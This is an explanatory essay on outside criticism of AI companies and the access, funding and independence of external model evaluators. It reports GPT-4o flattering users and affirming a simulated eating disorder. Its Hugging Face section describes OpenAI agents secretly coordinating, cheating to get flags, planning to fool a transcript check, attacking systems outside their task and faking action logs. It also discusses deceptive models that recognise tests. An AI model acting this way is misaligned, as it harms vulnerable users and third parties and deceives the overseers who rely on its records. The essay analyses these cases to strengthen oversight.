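People who lose nothing when a company delays a model find it easier to conclude that it should, because they have less cause for motivated reasoning. The philosopher Helen Longino gave another reason to want critics with different interests and values. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions. People who all share an assumption rarely state it, so they rarely test it.

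One of Longino's examples is the chipped stones that early humans left behind. Researchers who assumed that hunting by men had driven human evolution interpreted the stones as hunting tools. Others thought women's gathering had mattered more, and interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fitted both accounts. Longino concluded that the first group's assumption was hard to see until someone arrived with a different one, but not that the second group was right.

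AI tests depend on assumptions too. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in all 1,000 tests. This is good evidence of how it will respond after release only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The team that spent months designing the tests has a strong incentive to take this for granted.

Longino treated objectivity as something a community achieves through criticism, and she set four conditions for it. The community needs recognised places to publish criticism and shared standards for judging it. Its members must sometimes change their minds in response, and they must give qualified critics equal intellectual authority. An AI company that publishes its test results partly meets the first condition. But if outsiders can't repeat the tests, they don't have equal authority, and the company alone can decide whether to respond.

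Critics with different interests can also do harm, as scientists paid by the tobacco companies did. Longino's shared standards should help, since a critic whom no evidence could satisfy isn't following them. In practice, though, the people being criticized often decide which critics meet those standards.

### Distance from habits

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation gets used to danger. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, but one failed in the cold and hot gas escaped.

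NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known about damage to the rings for years. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rings at all, but engineers found erosion after a flight in 1981. They ran tests and calculated that a ring would still seal with more damage. They classed the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights brought more damage, they went through the same steps, now treating some erosion as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

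Suppose, to use an invented figure, that engineers accept each flight's damage if it is up to 20% worse than the last accepted level. After five such steps, they could be accepting about two and a half times the original damage (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5), even though no single decision looked reckless. A newcomer who compared the latest ring with the original design would see a much bigger change than colleagues who compared it with the previous flight's.

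Vaughan argued that people mostly followed the rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. In her account, pressure to launch had become such an ordinary part of the work that nobody had to mention it. This makes the problem harder to fix, because replacing a few bad managers would have left the habits in place.

The case is weaker evidence for outsiders than it first appears. Investigators knew which part had failed, whereas engineers in 1985 were dealing with many other faults. Vaughan stresses that the warnings about the rings looked mixed or routine at the time. The people who objected the night before the launch were also insiders. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. They couldn't prove from their data that the cold would make the seals fail,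 and their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the recommendation.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also overrode an expert hunch when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem reached users.

The flattery began in training, where OpenAI had its model write answers, scored them with several reward signals, and adjusted the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes the clicks probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

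OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions and usage of a small number of people who tried the new version with those of other users. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that it felt slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its tests before release measured it.

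OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over its testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon noticed the difference. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

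The users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, while some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts, so being an outsider was not enough to notice the flattery. In the trial, OpenAI measured users' clicks, preferences and usage, but after release outsiders could explain in words what bothered them, compare their experiences in public and try requests that nobody at the company had thought of.

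The number of users also matters, especially for detecting rare harms. Suppose one user in 10,000 would get a dangerous answer because of an illness they mention. A trial with 5,000 users would have about a 61% chance of including no such person, while a release to 100 million people would reach about 10,000 of them. These figures are invented, but a release of that size is realistic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. A wide release will therefore reveal problems that no internal test could, but some users will discover them by being harmed.

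Like NASA, OpenAI trusted what it could measure over what experienced people felt. Its safety tests, which could block a release, concentrated on harm by malicious users, and its review of a model's personality was less formal. OpenAI expected the update to make only a subtle change, so it didn't draw attention to it in advance. But it reversed the update within days, whereas NASA kept flying with damaged seals for more than four years. Software is much easier to withdraw than a rocket design, and ChatGPT's users complained immediately.

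Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check what its tests showed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had criticised the company's first statement as "relatively thin" and was delighted by the longer one. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to let volunteers try some new versions early and give direct feedback. That feedback could include things a thumbs-up doesn't capture, although people who volunteer may be less vulnerable than the user in the example above.

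OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users already knew they were asking for such advice, but it had not been a primary focus of OpenAI's safety work.

### Different knowledge

People from another field sometimes solve problems that specialists could not. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website for prize contests. The companies' own laboratories had failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of trying. Each company described its problem in two or three pages, set a deadline and offered a prize (about $30,000 on average). It then judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

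Up to 80,000 scientists could see the problems. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems, or about 30%. One company had observed a disease effect during its research and couldn't tell whether it meant something was toxic, even after consulting specialists. A scientist trained in protein crystallography, the study of proteins' structure, solved the problem with methods common in her field.

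To find out whether this was typical, the researchers surveyed the people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable answers. Each respondent rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). After the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent and for who chose to enter, each extra point of distance from their field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. When the researchers left out people who had worked in teams, the link was weaker still (p = 0.11), which they attributed to the smaller sample.

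These outsiders were rarely amateurs. About two-thirds had doctorates, and the average rating was only 2.9, so most thought the problem was fairly close to their own field. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, while the others spent 33. Almost three-quarters of the winners adapted something they or someone else had already developed. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against concluding that the most distant expert is the best choice, because people who thought a problem was far beyond them probably never entered.

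A later study of the same website, *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (Acar and van den Ende, 2016), surveyed 230 people who had entered contests with a declared winner. Distance from the field did not by itself predict winning. Outsiders did better when they combined hard work with a narrow range of knowledge, and insiders did better when they combined it with knowledge from many fields. If this also holds for AI safety, a sociologist would contribute more by studying one safety problem thoroughly than by commenting on the whole subject, and AI researchers could gain some of the outsider's advantage by reading more widely.

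The contests were an easy place for outsiders to help, because the companies had described the problem and could recognise a good answer. An AI company can run a similar contest for ways to make its model reveal dangerous instructions, since it can test each attack, but it can't easily test plans for controlling a future superintelligence. It also can't run a contest on a problem it hasn't noticed, and it is unlikely to offer a prize for arguments against its own business.

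### Diverse groups and the best performers

If outsiders can sometimes do what specialists can't, a company might do better with a mixed group than with the best individuals it can find. In their 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large pool of people will beat a group of the pool's best performers.

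In an invented example, a problem has four possible answers, worth 50, 70, 80 and 100 points. Ana and Ben each start from one of the answers and improve it as far as they can. When they work together, they take turns until neither can improve it further.

| Starting answer | Ana's result | Ben's result | Result together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
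| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 85 | 80 | 100 |

Ana is better than Ben, but she always gets stuck at 80, where Ben can help. Suppose half the people in a very large pool are like Ana and half are like Ben. The two best performers will both be like Ana, and because they get stuck in the same place, they average 85. A random pair does better, averaging 91.25, because it contains one of each half the time, two Anas a quarter of the time and two Bens a quarter of the time.

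The result depends on several conditions. Solvers must never make an answer worse, and they must always recognise a better one. For every answer except the best, someone in the pool must be able to improve on it. One type of solver must be the best individually, and the pool must be large enough to contain many copies of that type.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because it needed a further assumption. She also argued that the corrected version was trivial, because in a large enough pool the best performers are all copies of one person, and other people can unsurprisingly add something to such a group. If the pool contained only one Ana and one Ben, they would be its two best performers, and choosing people for diversity would gain nothing. Thompson also objected to drawing lessons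 about human groups from this kind of mathematics.

Thompson's criticism is right about the theorem, which can't show that a random group of citizens would beat a group of different experts. Hong and Page also ran computer simulations without exact clones, in which random groups did slightly better because the best performers tended to use similar methods. Thompson replied that the simulations showed the usefulness of randomness in a search, not of diversity among people. The more modest idea that experts who think alike get stuck in the same places still stands. How much this matters for AI depends on how alike the experts are.

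### How closed the AI safety field is

Many AI safety researchers have entered the field by a similar route. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a typical example, in which a computer science student joins a university group and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, along with online forums about humanity's long-term future. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends free time reading safety papers on the same forums.

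Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. The researchers looked at four places where this community forms and spreads its ideas: forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

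A government that consults an employee of a developer, a university researcher and a think tank may therefore get less independent advice than it expects. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If all three got their opinion from the same forum, that falls to 70%. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the work of Ahmed and colleagues to argue for a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that people outside the community could challenge their claims.

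The research by Ahmed and colleagues doesn't show that the community's beliefs are wrong. People can reach a true conclusion by the same route, and a group that spent years on a neglected danger would naturally develop its own forums and vocabulary.

Some people who work in AI safety have complained that the field is too closed. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety specialists on behalf of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight said the field was too insular. Among other things, they thought researchers had dismissed AI ethics, neglected academic journals and social science, and put newcomers off with jargon. Four said too many people adopted the opinions of a few leading thinkers. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, thought many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring." Three said the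 field was too close to the big AI companies.

These numbers are minimums, because McLean didn't ask everyone about every topic. He chose people for their seniority and variety, and all of them took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. But they disagreed more than he had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story that an AI system with the wrong goals would seize control, while two explicitly rejected it.

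The interviews are more than two years old and the field has grown a lot since, but more recent work suggests that it is still fairly closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community whose members often live with, date and fund one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also funds Transformer, as the article discloses. According to the article, language researchers have also complained that newcomers studying the insides of models tend to reinvent existing methods.

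AI safety researchers have good reasons for some of their insularity. Academics long dismissed fears about advanced AI as fringe, so the people who had those fears built their own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. A small group whose members trust each other can also share results quickly, but fewer people check those results.

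Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers is also fragile because so few people connect the two groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that removing a small number of these people or their papers from its network would leave the groups much more separated. A few retirements or job changes could have the same effect.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) quotes an expert who observed that AI safety had not yet accepted studies of people as a necessary part of testing. This gap matters to the GPT-4o episode because studying how people respond to flattery over several weeks would be one way to catch what automated questions miss. The paper also warns of "human-washing", which means adding a few human subjects to make a study look valid. A company could do this by recruiting 50 volunteers for an afternoon and announcing that it had tested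 its chatbot's effect on mental health.

The definition of AI safety can create a blind spot. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the idea that the field includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that in practice many researchers and organisations talk about it more narrowly, often in terms of future catastrophes. A doctor who studies chatbots' advice on eating disorders is doing safety research under the broad definition, but people who use the narrow one may never invite her to their conferences or fund her work.

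### What outsiders get wrong

An outsider with a fresh view may simply not know the facts. Companies have unpublished test results, accident reports and failed experiments, so a proposal that looks obvious from outside may already have failed inside. Outsiders can't tell whether the company tried the idea and it failed, or never tried it because it would cost too much.

They also repeat objections that specialists have already answered. A common one is that an AI system can't threaten anyone because it is only a brain in a vat. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told McLean that a system about as capable as he is could be a serious danger if it could copy itself and run cheaply. People may reject that answer, but repeating the objection doesn't help. The idea that software can't act in the world is also harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

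Sorting useful objections from useless ones takes time. Suppose a safety team receives 200 outside objections a year, spends two hours on each, and finds four that are both new and right. Finding each useful objection then takes 100 hours. That would be worthwhile if one of them prevented a release like the GPT-4o update, but a busy team will be tempted to listen only to people it knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer how he responds to an unknown applicant: "Well, now I have to vet you." His concern is sensible, but it also helps keep outsiders out of the field.

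Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Trout, who recommends compulsory insurance for AI developers, works for an AI insurer. A professor may want research grants, and a campaign group needs supporters who are worried enough to donate. Outsiders are useful critics because their interests differ from a developer's, but their own claims need the same scrutiny.

Being outside the companies doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a large panel of AI experts, said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel isn't limited to outsiders, so this doesn't prove that insiders forecast better. But insiders have an advantage because they can see an unreleased model solve a problem months before outsiders hear about it. Outsiders who dismiss the companies' predictions as marketing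 may be discounting this early evidence.

### Which questions suit outsiders

Outsiders are most likely to help when the evidence is public and the relevant skill comes from outside AI. A lawyer can judge whether a court would ever find a danger "imminent" under Anthropic's draft bill, and a clinician can recognise a harmful reply to someone with an eating disorder. A careful reader with no technical training can notice that a company has dropped a promise from its safety policy.

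Outsiders are also well placed to question what everyone inside takes for granted, such as whether the company should be building a particular system at all. An employee who raises that question puts their own job in doubt. An outsider may still get the answer wrong, but risks much less by asking.

Outsiders are least likely to help with questions that depend on unreleased models or on details of training. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked where people were considering new designs that might hide a model's reasoning, so they could warn about them. An outsider would also struggle to explain why a model misbehaved in one internal test, since the test might be faulty. And people who have already used the models are better placed to forecast what they will do in the next few months.

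Many questions need both kinds of knowledge. A psychologist who spent an hour with the new GPT-4o might well have noticed the danger of its flattery before OpenAI released it. But OpenAI had not announced the update, so a psychologist outside the company would not have known there was a new version.

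## Outside evaluators: access, money and independence

AI companies let some outsiders see unreleased models and internal records, and what these evaluators can discover depends on what the company shows them. The credibility of their reports also depends on who chose the evaluators, who pays them and who can stop them from publishing.

### From a subscription to a desk in the office

Anyone can test a released chatbot by asking it questions. Researchers call this black-box access, because they see what goes into the model and what comes out but nothing in between. It is enough to find harmful medical advice or a trick that gets round a model's safeguards, and nobody has to approve the results. The nonprofit METR has studied the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without help from the companies that made them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

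Public access comes too late to stop a bad release, so companies also give evaluators access to models beforehand. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, it gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought may notice that a model reached a correct answer by cheating. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. The time evaluators get has ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

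Evaluators also have private test questions to protect. If a company sees them, it can train its next model to answer them, which makes the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a good arrangement must protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions.

White-box access lets evaluators look inside a model while it produces an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that evaluators need this to learn why a model behaved as it did. They might then be able to tell whether a model refuses a harmful request because it has learned to avoid harm or because it has recognised a test.

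Access to documents can be as useful to outside evaluators as access to the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, its staff read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the public version of the report left out. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

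The deepest access covers a company's internal data and staff. For a report published on 5 November, METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and studied internal data that the company supplied between mid-August and late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable.

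Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so the public couldn't check those conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to develop AI faster. The second reason would apply even to a company that didn't care about profit. Still, readers now had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

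### What OpenAI's records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems in July 2026, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been trying to do. OpenAI invited in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events.

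On 8 July OpenAI started a test in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software. An agent proved it had succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. They found that they were all installing software through the same internal store and could leave each other messages by creating folders there. About 1,200 agents used this message board.

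Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and disqualify them, so hundreds of them set about fooling that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it, so the cheat would have worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

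METR's evidence suggests that OpenAI should address impossible tasks, a shared software store, and models that try any available route when they can't succeed honestly. Better protection for the answers might have been enough if the agents had only been stealing them. The investigators also found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The faking was on a small scale, but companies rely on such records to supervise their models.

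OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then had them back twice, for six days in all, to answer questions raised by their drafts. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent handing out much of the work. Cotra said the team had understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

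Three investigators had six days to get through 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or about 72 each per day. They could read them only in OpenAI's offices, so they gave much of the reading to AI models. Wijk said the models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own explanations.

OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought was probably more important. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the attorney general is right, the best outside investigation so far covered roughly a week of a much longer series of incidents.

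OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version included more than 100 raw extracts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. That statement is useful because readers can learn how much the cuts matter without seeing what was cut.

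METR later called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the company's fixes would work. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, far longer than six days.

### Apollo's case for looking at training

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a test just before release would have come after the damage.

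Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, says that a finished model can be harder to test than one still in training. Models are increasingly able to detect tests, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

Suppose one model in ten is secretly deceptive. An honest model passes a test 95% of the time, and a deceptive model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose the deceptive model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, like an honest one. A pass then leaves the chance at 10%, so the evaluator has learned nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show that running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

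Training records might reveal deception that tests of the finished model miss. If a developer rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes in thousands of exercises, for example, an evaluator could find the faulty reward in the training data. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs. They could read the sensitive material and publish only their conclusion, so the developer would keep its secrets. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But it argues that spotting deception takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist organisation could use those skills at several companies. This works only if many companies take part.

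Apollo would get more work if they did, but its argument doesn't depend on Apollo being the evaluator. UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, has a related proposal to test a model at intervals through its life, for example when a model in training passes the previous best score and when a developer later connects it to new tools. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but can't replace them. This position is convenient for developers, but the Hugging Face investigation supports it, because the three visitors could not have begun without OpenAI's staff and data.

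### The terms of October and November 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had desks, company computers and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors. This was the first step in a plan Dario Amodei published in September. The six could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worried about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it said it would try to share such details when the stakes justified it. The six also work apart from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

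METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These terms were better for evaluators than the companies had first wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Anthropic made concessions late in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had published the terms it wanted from all developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits and redactions.

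Anthropic groups its outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic says new partners must show they can keep information confidential before they move up. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has begun talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

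Anthropic requires that its evaluators neither own a stake in it nor depend on it for money. Yet it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. It says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead. Hugging Face would also be an awkward choice, because Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, sells chips to AI developers and bought Anthropic stock in November.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is studying the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability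 company, is analysing the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

A dash in the table means that none of the accounts named here gives that term. All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can at least decline to renew one when it expires.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | Transcripts and messages, in OpenAI's offices, for six days | None, but about $400,000 in free API credits | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | OpenAI set the dates |
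| METR at Anthropic | Desks, computers and internal tools; no customer data, privileged documents or architecture | None, but METR accepts free model access | No veto; narrow cuts, which METR can dispute in public | Anthropic; no law requires it |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | – | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the first phase | Limited at this early stage | Anthropic |
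| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | – | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be cut | Lasts four months; OpenAI decides on any extension |
| METR at OpenAI (November) | Models and records from one training run | None, under METR's usual policy | – | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | – | – | OpenAI |
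| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings | OpenAI |

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had not kept that promise, although he liked its choice of assessors and was glad it had started voluntarily. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved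 list.

The approved list matters because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after their contacts with outside groups, and an employee who remembers this may prefer not to write to Apollo.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer says that the company skipped a safety test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could still report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but readers who learned of a refusal wouldn't know whether the missing fact was trivial or alarming.

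The advantage of OpenAI's plan is that four groups with different methods are less likely to all miss a problem than a single group is. At Anthropic, only METR has employee-like access, so no other outsider is well placed to notice what METR misses.

### How independent METR is

METR has become the evaluator both companies rely on most, so doubts about it apply to much of the system. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, says METR isn't meaningfully independent, is understaffed, and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

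Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack authority. METR can publish a warning, but it can't delay a model or fine anyone. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Karpf replies that bank examiners are effective because the government requires them and can impose huge fines.

The complaint about staff is also fair. METR used three people, one of them borrowed, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and has six at Anthropic. A larger team would help, but so would more time, and OpenAI controlled how much time METR had.

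The evidence on independence is mixed. METR and many of Anthropic's staff came out of the same AI safety movement, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has criticised METR for those ties. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it does accept free use of their models, which it needs for its work. Its money comes from individuals, charitable organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Refusing a company's money does not guarantee neutrality, since people on a fixed fee in the valuation experiments by Moore and colleagues still favoured the side they worked for.

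METR has still published conclusions that the companies might have preferred to avoid. It found the argument in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. Two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, METR also reported that the company was improving its models twice as fast, while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. The criticism of the risk report is better evidence of independence, because investors may have welcomed the news of faster progress, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

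In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR's investigators wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They had been aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and this had affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. Few evaluators would admit this much, and the admission makes the report more credible. It also confirms that a company can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it, because the company can refuse access next time.

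Karpf is more worried about salaries. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that while working alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

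Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. METR receives no such fees, so the comparison with Andersen fits a paid consultancy better than it fits METR. Karpf's point about jobs is stronger, because METR's disclosures contain an example.

### Gaps in the evaluators' standard

METR's report on Anthropic's speed involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the case to criticise AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The AEF-1 checklist, which METR fills in for its reports, includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". METR correctly answered no because the evaluator had not taken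 the job.

METR disclosed the job talks in its own post, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and job talks would surely count, but someone who only worked through the checklist could miss them. Disclosure also leaves the conflict in place. Readers who know about the talks still can't tell whether they led someone to soften a sentence. Taking the person involved off the team would have removed that doubt.

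The checklist also doesn't cover recent jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI complaining that its research was turning into advocacy, then joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Given how Cunningham left, any bias might well be against OpenAI, but readers should still know he worked there. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily copy that rule and add a question about job offers.

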